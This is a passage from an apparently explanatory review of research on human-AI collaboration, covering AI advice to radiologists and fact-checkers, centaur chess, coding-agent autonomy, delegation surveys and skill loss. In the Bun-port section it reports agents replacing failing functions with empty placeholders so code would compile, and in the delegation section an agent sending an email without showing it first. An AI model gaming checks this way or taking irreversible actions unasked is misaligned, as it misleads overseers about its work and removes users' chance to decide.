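where the odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. With correct reasoning, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence counts only what it adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. The radiologists therefore gave the AI far too little weight. If a radiologist is undecided and receives independent evidence that favours disease by 9 to 1, the probability should rise from 50% to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, it rises only to 64%.

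In this model, giving good advice too little weight wastes some of it but can't make anyone worse off. The harm comes from the second error, double counting, which was described earlier in the theory of shared clues. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same images, but the radiologists treated the AI's estimates as separate evidence.

This can even push a judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on the image puts the chance at 40%. The AI says 30%. If the AI saw the same shadow and is the better reader, the radiologist should move down towards 30%. But 30% is high compared with the 10% for an average patient. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence of disease will move up, to about 49% if they give the AI the weight of 0.26 and their own view full weight. In the data, radiologists' estimates rose on average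 when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best system would leave most cases either to a radiologist or the AI and would rarely use a radiologist with AI advice. This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make errors when they combine the AI's estimates with their own information. Far more cases would be suitable for advice if radiologists combined the information correctly, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. The system in the experiment is also several years old. A better one would be more accurate on its own, but it would not by itself correct how people use its estimates.

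In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests two remedies, training people to combine probabilities and building AI that concentrates on what the person is not already looking at, so that its estimate is separate evidence. Such a system might be a better adviser even if it is less accurate alone.

The clinical history in this experiment resembles a hidden objective in that it is useful information the person has and the AI lacks. This was a reason to keep the radiologist involved, but not to show the radiologist the AI's estimate.

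### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If people use advice badly, a system can instead send some cases to the AI and others to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this form of partial delegation on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. They could search the web, and they saw the probability of being true that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, assigned to each statement. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

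When GPT-4o was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the model. When it was fairly confident, they did worse than if they had simply followed it. They also made less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. From these results, the researchers calculated how often different arrangements would be right:

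| Arrangement | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

The best arrangement lets the AI decide alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and leaves the other cases to people. Nearly all of the arrangement's advantage comes from this division, since showing people the AI's probability on their cases adds only 0.3 percentage points. In a second experiment with new participants, the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions.

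Fact-checkers and radiologists both gave AI predictions too little influence, but apparently for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI about the right weight but gave their own judgment far too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Showing such people how accurate the AI is may help less than showing them how often they are wrong.

The gains from dividing the cases may not last as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

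Results for people working with AI were more favourable in breast cancer screening. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. AI support did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

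This doesn't contradict the experiment with chest X-rays. Besides advising, the AI in the Swedish trial sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading work. Part of the benefit may therefore come from directing attention to the right cases. The trial also compared AI support with ordinary screening and not with AI alone, so it is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. It does show that the radiologists' failure to benefit in the X-ray experiment doesn't apply to all medical advice from AI.

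Dividing cases by confidence is riskier when the AI does not know the objective. The method works for fact-checking because the researchers could correct the AI's probabilities by comparing them with known answers. An agent that has overlooked one of its user's wishes may be very confident but wrong, like the agents in AM-Bench that rarely asked about missing constraints. The method therefore requires the AI's confidence to account for uncertainty about what the person wants as well as about the facts.

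### Advising only when it is likely to help

Another option is to leave every decision to the person but give advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first gave their own estimate for each of 50 defendants. In some groups, they could then see an algorithm's estimate and revise their own.

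The idea came from an earlier experiment in which people always saw the algorithm's estimate after giving their own. Their first answer was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases. When it was more accurate, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final answer worse 32% of the time. Noti and Chen therefore trained a second model on past estimates to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person, and showed the algorithm's estimate only in those cases.

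They scored each final estimate as one minus the squared error. Someone who gives a 30% risk to a defendant who does violate the terms has an error of 0.7 and scores 0.51.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
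| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The trained model gave advice in 37% of cases and was right about whether to give it 74% of the time. People with this selective advice did significantly better than those who always received it, and they took the advice much more seriously. In the group that received advice at random, people who saw less of it also followed it more readily. This resembles Tong's argument that a machine should keep its questions rare so that they work as warnings. The last row of the table is a theoretical limit, because only someone who already knows the outcome can time advice perfectly.

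The improvement is small in absolute terms. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so predicting a 30% risk for every defendant would score about 0.78, the same as people scored with selective advice. The experiment shows that people do better with well-timed advice than with constant advice, but not that they are good at this task. The participants were online workers, and judges may use advice differently.

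Selective advice also preserved some independent judgment. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate them. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and these participants almost stopped giving zero themselves. People without advice gave zero in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did, while people with selective advice gave it in 11.0%. Such imitation would be particularly harmful if the AI could learn what a person wants only from that person's own view, because it would increasingly be learning from its own suggestions.

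Deciding when to give advice requires a record of who was right in the past. Noti and Chen had one because their data showed which defendants had violated the terms of their release. Nobody has such a record for a traveller's first holiday with a new assistant, although the traveller could build one by rating each trip afterwards.

Part of the objective stayed hidden even in this experiment. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people given selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they also missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a judge weighs detaining someone needlessly against releasing someone who will break the terms. The model that timed the advice had no information about that weighting and treated both errors alike.

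## Records of real use: centaur chess, coding agents and surveys

Participants in experiments usually use an unfamiliar assistant for about an hour. Records of real use cover much longer periods. The chess records go back to 1998, which is long enough to show what happens to the person's role as the machine keeps improving.

### Centaur chess

A centaur is a human-machine team in which the person keeps the final decision. The term comes from a form of chess that Garry Kasparov introduced in June 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov called it Advanced Chess and played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both players could test ideas on a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, but they chose every move themselves, so the assistance was advisory. The six-game match ended in a 3–3 tie.

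In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs who were experts in chess software won, though many had expected a grandmaster to win. Skill at working with the programs seems to have mattered more than skill at chess. People added much less by 2017, when an engine won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes and the best centaur (a human-computer team) came third.

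Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use any engine, so their games show what a patient person can still add to an engine's play. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of every world championship final. Draws made up 25.9% of games in the first final (1950–1953), 43.8% in the 14th (1994–1999) and 93.4% in the 30th (2017–2019). The share fell to 87.5% in the 32nd (2020–2022), but one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games.

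Jon Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd final, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how the human contribution shrank. In 2017, Edwards could still beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a surprising 12th move that was "human inspired and computer confirmed". Engines had underrated the move because they had not searched deeply enough. Stronger engines based on neural networks then closed most of these gaps. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

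The human player's remaining role is mostly to choose which kind of game to play. In one game of that final, Edwards picked an opening that the opponent had handled badly before and that allowed long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns. Edwards needed 37 moves to induce a single pawn advance. The next step of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, long enough for a draw under the rules. The game ended in a draw.

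In 2005, Arno Nickel beat the strongest chess computer of the time in a correspondence match. His *Not all draws are the same* (2025) puts the share of draws at about 98% in many current tournaments. Organisers are now testing a scoring system that gives more points for some draws than for others, to separate the players.

This history is weak evidence about hidden objectives, because the rules of chess fully define a win and a programmer can give that definition to an engine. A person could add only skill, and the engines overtook human skill. A traveller using an AI to plan a trip also contributes knowledge of their own tastes, which remains useful when the AI gets better at planning. The AI may learn those tastes over time, but it has to learn them from the traveller.

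### A program whose behaviour was already written down

Some software projects come close to chess in this respect. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for faults. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

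The goal was to reproduce Bun in another language, and most of that goal was already written down where the agents could read it. The old code showed what Bun should do in each situation. Bun's test suite, with more than a million checks, was written in a third language, so it also worked on the new version. An agent unsure about some behaviour could look it up instead of asking.

Sumner still made the decisions that neither the code nor the tests could settle. The first was whether to rewrite Bun at all. Sumner was tired of crashes and memory leaks, which Rust helps to prevent, but could have imposed stricter coding rules in Zig instead. Sumner also decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, so that the team could still maintain it. Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and the agents tried it on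 three files before translating all 1,448.

After that, Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' output. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point the agents had to get every part of the program to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a runnable form. Some did this by replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The tests would probably have exposed many of the placeholders later, but fixing them then would have taken more work.

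Sumner also decided when the work was good enough. Before merging the new code into the main version, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any. Even then, Sumner was not yet confident enough to release it to all users.

The new version passed every test but had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The team has fixed all 19 regressions. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed in July that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was running on the new version.

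The port is a case of partial delegation in which the person approved very few individual steps. So little approval was enough because the objective was unusually easy to look up and test. A new product has no old version to match, so its developers would have to supply much more of the objective themselves.

### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used Claude Code in ordinary work in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent.

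People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Automatic approval therefore isn't necessarily full delegation, since a user who watches the agent can still veto its actions, but it comes close when the user isn't watching.

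The figures compare users at different stages, so some of the change may come from who keeps using the tool. People who dislike handing work over may quit long before their 750th session. Some who stay may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later found the setting.

Approving each action is not always a real check. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone can't show whether approval protects anyone, because it could come from careful users rejecting the 7% of actions that were bad or from careless users rejecting 7% at random.

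Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
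| To get test results or information for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

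Claude offered a choice of approaches almost three times as often as it asked about a vague request. Offering choices suits people with a tacit objective, although many of these choices probably concerned technical methods. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections. In benchmarks, agents often failed to ask about gaps in their instructions, but here users seem to have filled some of these gaps without being asked. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

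Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67% of actions) than on very simple ones (87%). One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as with the household robot that asks before touching each cushion. These figures are rough because Anthropic can't see whether customers review the work later. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test the result and undo mistakes.

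### What people say they would hand over

The survey of 289 US adults by Wheeler and colleagues gives a broader picture than data from programmers. Each respondent rated nine of its 45 tasks, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The question was how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it:

| Amount of the task | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
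| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Even when respondents could assume that the AI was capable of the whole task, they wanted to hand over all of it in only about one case in seven. The share was highest for communication (25.3%) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (10.0%), where 31.8% of ratings were for no AI at all.

Respondents trusted a human worker and a human-AI team about equally, at 3.41 and 3.43 out of 5, and an AI agent less, at 3.02. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much they wanted to hand over. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors. How much collaboration people thought a task needed didn't predict how much they wanted to hand over either, which suggests that many want the AI to do much of the work while they stay involved. Respondents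 were answering about imagined situations, and most of them knew AI well and liked it.

Students who used a real agent drew a sharper line. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated it on scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
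|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students objected. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". For this student, reading the draft was a way to find out what the email should say, so the instruction to send it did not fully state the objective.

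High stakes alone didn't have this effect. Submitting the wrong file could lose a student a grade, but the agent only gave advice by identifying a file that the student could check. The email was irreversible, went to another person and had the lowest rating for success, so some of the distrust may reflect a weaker result. In a wider survey of 64 students at the same university, only 6% preferred full delegation and 5% full manual control, while 42% were comfortable sharing control.

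Students in another study were less cautious. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks on a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary website, another could also give instructions to an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The two groups with an assistant sent it about as many messages for deletions as for looking things up (0.39 per task for each), and the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. About half of the variation in use came from differences between students, some of whom rarely used the assistant even when told to rely on it.

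The two results are compatible. The deletions were part of an exercise, so a mistake would have had no consequences for the students, and the task description told them what to delete. The email left much more unspecified. Dizon and colleagues also point out that counting messages can't distinguish careful from careless delegation. Students may have checked deletions more closely without delegating them less often.

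### Do people choose what serves them?

Of these records, only the website study compared people with and without AI under otherwise similar conditions. Students averaged 10.0 clicks per task on the ordinary website, 8.1 when they could choose to use the assistant and 5.7 when told to rely on it. Average times did not differ significantly, at 48, 52 and 47 seconds. The study did not measure satisfaction, and because the tasks had fixed correct outcomes, it could not test how well the assistant served a hidden objective.

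Anthropic's figures on its own staff include a success rate but no comparison group. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent had improved, so the figures don't show that stepping in less improved the results. None of the students with OpenClaw tried a version that asked before sending, which might have improved the emails or only added a click to each one.

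People can also prefer an option that doesn't get them the best score. In the bargaining experiment, more than twice as many players preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate, although groups gained more with the delegate. An experienced programmer who approves everything automatically could be making the opposite mistake, saving a little effort now but missing errors that appear much later.

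But a preference can also reveal part of the objective that a score leaves out. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who worried more that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less, even after accounting for how much they trusted the AI. The effect was small, about a sixth that of trust. Someone who enjoys planning a trip loses part of what they want if an AI does all the planning, even if the itinerary is perfect.

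## Skill loss: trials, classrooms and clinics

Using an AI can weaken a person's ability to work alone in three ways. An experienced person may lose a skill (deskilling), a beginner may never acquire it, and someone who still has it may give up sooner once the AI is gone. A single test can't always distinguish these problems, but their remedies differ. An expert may only need regular practice, a beginner has to learn the skill, and someone who gives up too soon may just need a better reason to continue.

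When the AI is switched off, the person loses its help, so a drop in performance at that point is not evidence of any of these. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore proposes two separate measures for AI tools that help people check facts. The tool-removal cost is the difference between performance with and without the tool at the same point in time. The epistemic transfer effect is how much earlier use of the tool changes later performance on new cases without it, compared with spending the practice time another way.

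Suppose people who have practised with an AI judge 90% of claims correctly with it and 70% without it. Without AI, people who practised alone judge 75% correctly, and people who didn't practise judge 65%. Removing the AI lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. In the unaided test, people who practised with the AI score 5 points lower than those who practised alone but 5 points higher than those who didn't practise. These figures don't show that anyone has lost a skill, since that requires comparing people with their own earlier performance. Trattner also wants the unaided test to come after a delay, whereas most experiments have tested people within minutes.

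### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor still handles the camera and makes every decision, so the AI only advises. The system was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

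In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. Zhou (2025), in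 *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and thinks the patient groups probably still differed despite the adjustment. The largest drop, 12.1 points, also occurred at the centre with the highest initial rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall even when nothing else changes.

Doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI switched on than before it arrived (25.3% of examinations versus 28.4%), which is another reason for doubt, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors got worse and the AI made up for part of the loss. But a change in patients or workload would also lower detection both with and without AI.

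Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and kept working without AI on days when it was off, so they had little opportunity to forget. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which is more like giving up sooner than forgetting.

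A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection without AI over the three years after one centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived seemed to improve. This study is also observational and covers only one centre, but deskilling had far more time to appear in three years than in three months. Neither study gives reason to doubt that AI helps while it is on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports higher detection with AI in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals.

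The clearest cases of forgetting come from older automation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team. A group of accountants had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Trattner cites work by Casner and colleagues on pilots of highly automated aircraft, whose rarely practised skills deteriorated. The decline was worst for mental skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. The accountants and pilots had left part of their work to a machine, whereas the Polish doctors still did all of theirs.

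### Never acquiring it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the help of written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. All 52 programmers then took a quiz without AI.

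The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had more practice at it. Those programmers ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves.

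Participants were randomly assigned, so the AI very likely caused the difference, but the experiment was small and lasted about an hour. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so participants had little reason to learn more than the tasks required. Someone who needed Trio for a job might have studied the AI's code more closely, or caught up over the following weeks.

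Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students at a school in Turkey attended four 90-minute sessions in which they had a mathematics lesson, practised, and then took an exam without any aids. During practice, a control group had only textbooks and notes, and a second group had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor with the same interface, but it followed teachers' instructions to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

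| Help during practice | Practice score compared with control group | Exam score compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Most students with the unrestricted chatbot asked it for the answer, and they often copied it without understanding it. Afterwards, they thought they had learned as much as the control group. Students with the guided tutor thought they had done better than the control group, although their exam results were about the same. So students can't rely on their own impressions to tell whether a form of help is harming them, and the practice scores were even more misleading.

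The guided tutor prevented the harm, but the experiment can't show that hints were the reason, because the tutor also had the correct solutions, while the unrestricted chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may have come from students learning wrong methods from the chatbot. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would remove this problem but might make copying even more tempting. The exam came right after the practice, so the experiment did not measure what students remembered later in the year.

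Two longer studies are observational. Trattner cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that covers 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. This conclusion depends on whether students who had not yet started using AI were a fair comparison for those who had. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. It relies on differences in how easily mathematics problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students work under supervision. The study concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Both studies agree with the experiment in Turkey and make it less likely that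 the effect is limited to one school or to the first few weeks with a new tool.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured persistence by giving people a button to skip a problem. The study recruited 1,222 US adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. People in the AI group first solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. A control group worked without AI. After about 10 minutes, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

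These are the results for the last three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed basic checks:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI use | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

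The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying. Weaker participants were therefore more likely to remain in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a short test given before anyone had access to AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the reading experiment.

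Skipping problems explains only part of the AI group's lower scores. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 9 percentage points higher than the control group's. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for 9 of the 16 points between the groups' scores. The same calculation gives at most 3 of 6 points in the second experiment and 7 of 13 in the third. The rest may come from less practice, or from people entering answers without trying very hard.

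Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up. Someone who has just received answers within seconds may find ordinary work unusually slow, and people who have not struggled with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both could apply to long-term use, but the experiments don't show that they do. The test began right after the AI was removed, when the contrast was greatest, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they tried, so the results may not apply to people who care about the outcome.

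Another weakness of online experiments is that people in the control group may secretly use AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, the researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help. If some of the control group used it anyway, their scores were too high and the true effect of AI is smaller than measured.

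### Does advice preserve skill better than delegation?

None of these experiments compared advice with an agent that does the entire task alone. In all of them, the AI answered questions in a chat window and the person wrote down the answer or pasted in the code, which counts as advisory assistance under the definition used here. But a student who copies every answer has still delegated the thinking, so how much skill people retain depends partly on whether they ask for answers or for explanations and hints.

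Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in their second experiment how they had mainly used the assistant. About 61% said they had asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. When they later worked without AI, the people who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, well below the 77% solved by the control group, which had never had the AI. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and those who had not used the assistant solved 89%.

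However, people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. They had similar scores on the short test before the experiment, but the people who ignored the AI later scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though neither group used AI. The short test therefore missed a difference between these two groups. Those who ignored the AI were probably more determined or better at hard fractions.

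Random assignment allows a rough correction for this, because the control group should contain the same mix of people as the AI group. If having the AI available made no difference to those who asked for hints or ignored it, the remaining 61% of the control group must have solved about 75% of the problems for the overall figure to be 77%. The people in the AI group who asked for answers solved 65%, so asking for answers would have lowered their score by about 10 points. If the people who asked for hints would have scored above 76% without AI, they lost something too, and those who asked for answers lost less than 10 points.

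Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how the programmers in their experiment used the AI, and found six patterns:

| How the programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left all the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
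| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The programmers who had the AI write everything finished about three and a half minutes faster than the 23-minute average without AI, but scored 28 points lower on the quiz. Those who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and were hardly any faster.

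The share of the code that the AI wrote does not explain the scores. Two people had the AI write the code and still scored highest, because they then asked questions until they understood it. People who kept working on the code but left the errors to the AI scored lowest. Each pattern of AI use included only two to seven people, so a single strong programmer could change the ranking. People with more interest in the subject may also simply have asked more questions.

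*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The study randomly varied the cost of help, but participants chose whether to ask for it. Those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often, which could explain the gap.

Randomised comparisons of different kinds of help provide stronger evidence, but there are few of them. The trial of the guided tutor in Turkey is the best example, apart from the uncertainty over the tutor's correct solutions. Trattner also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people recommended exercises with the help of an AI. Some saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative, and others saw explanations of that choice alone. The first group did better on their own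 immediately afterwards, so a small change in an AI's explanations can affect what people learn.

Some studies found that people learned more with AI than without it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a trial in which each student learned one topic in class and another from a guided AI tutor, and learned considerably more from the tutor. The tutor had all the correct solutions. Both results come from tools built for teaching, and the Harvard students took their tests at the end of each lesson.

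This evidence favours advice that leaves some of the thinking to the person, but it doesn't show that advice always preserves skill. The AI in the Polish centres gave doctors no finished work to copy, but the doctors may still have become less attentive. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code by themselves to do more harm than a chat window, because people do even less of the work. This is plausible and fits the accountants' experience, but nobody has tested it by randomly assigning people to an adviser or an agent.

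### When people keep what they gained

Customer support agents seem to have learned from an AI adviser that was not built for teaching. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 support agents. The AI suggested replies during live conversations, and agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gains were largest among new and less skilled agents. When the AI was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

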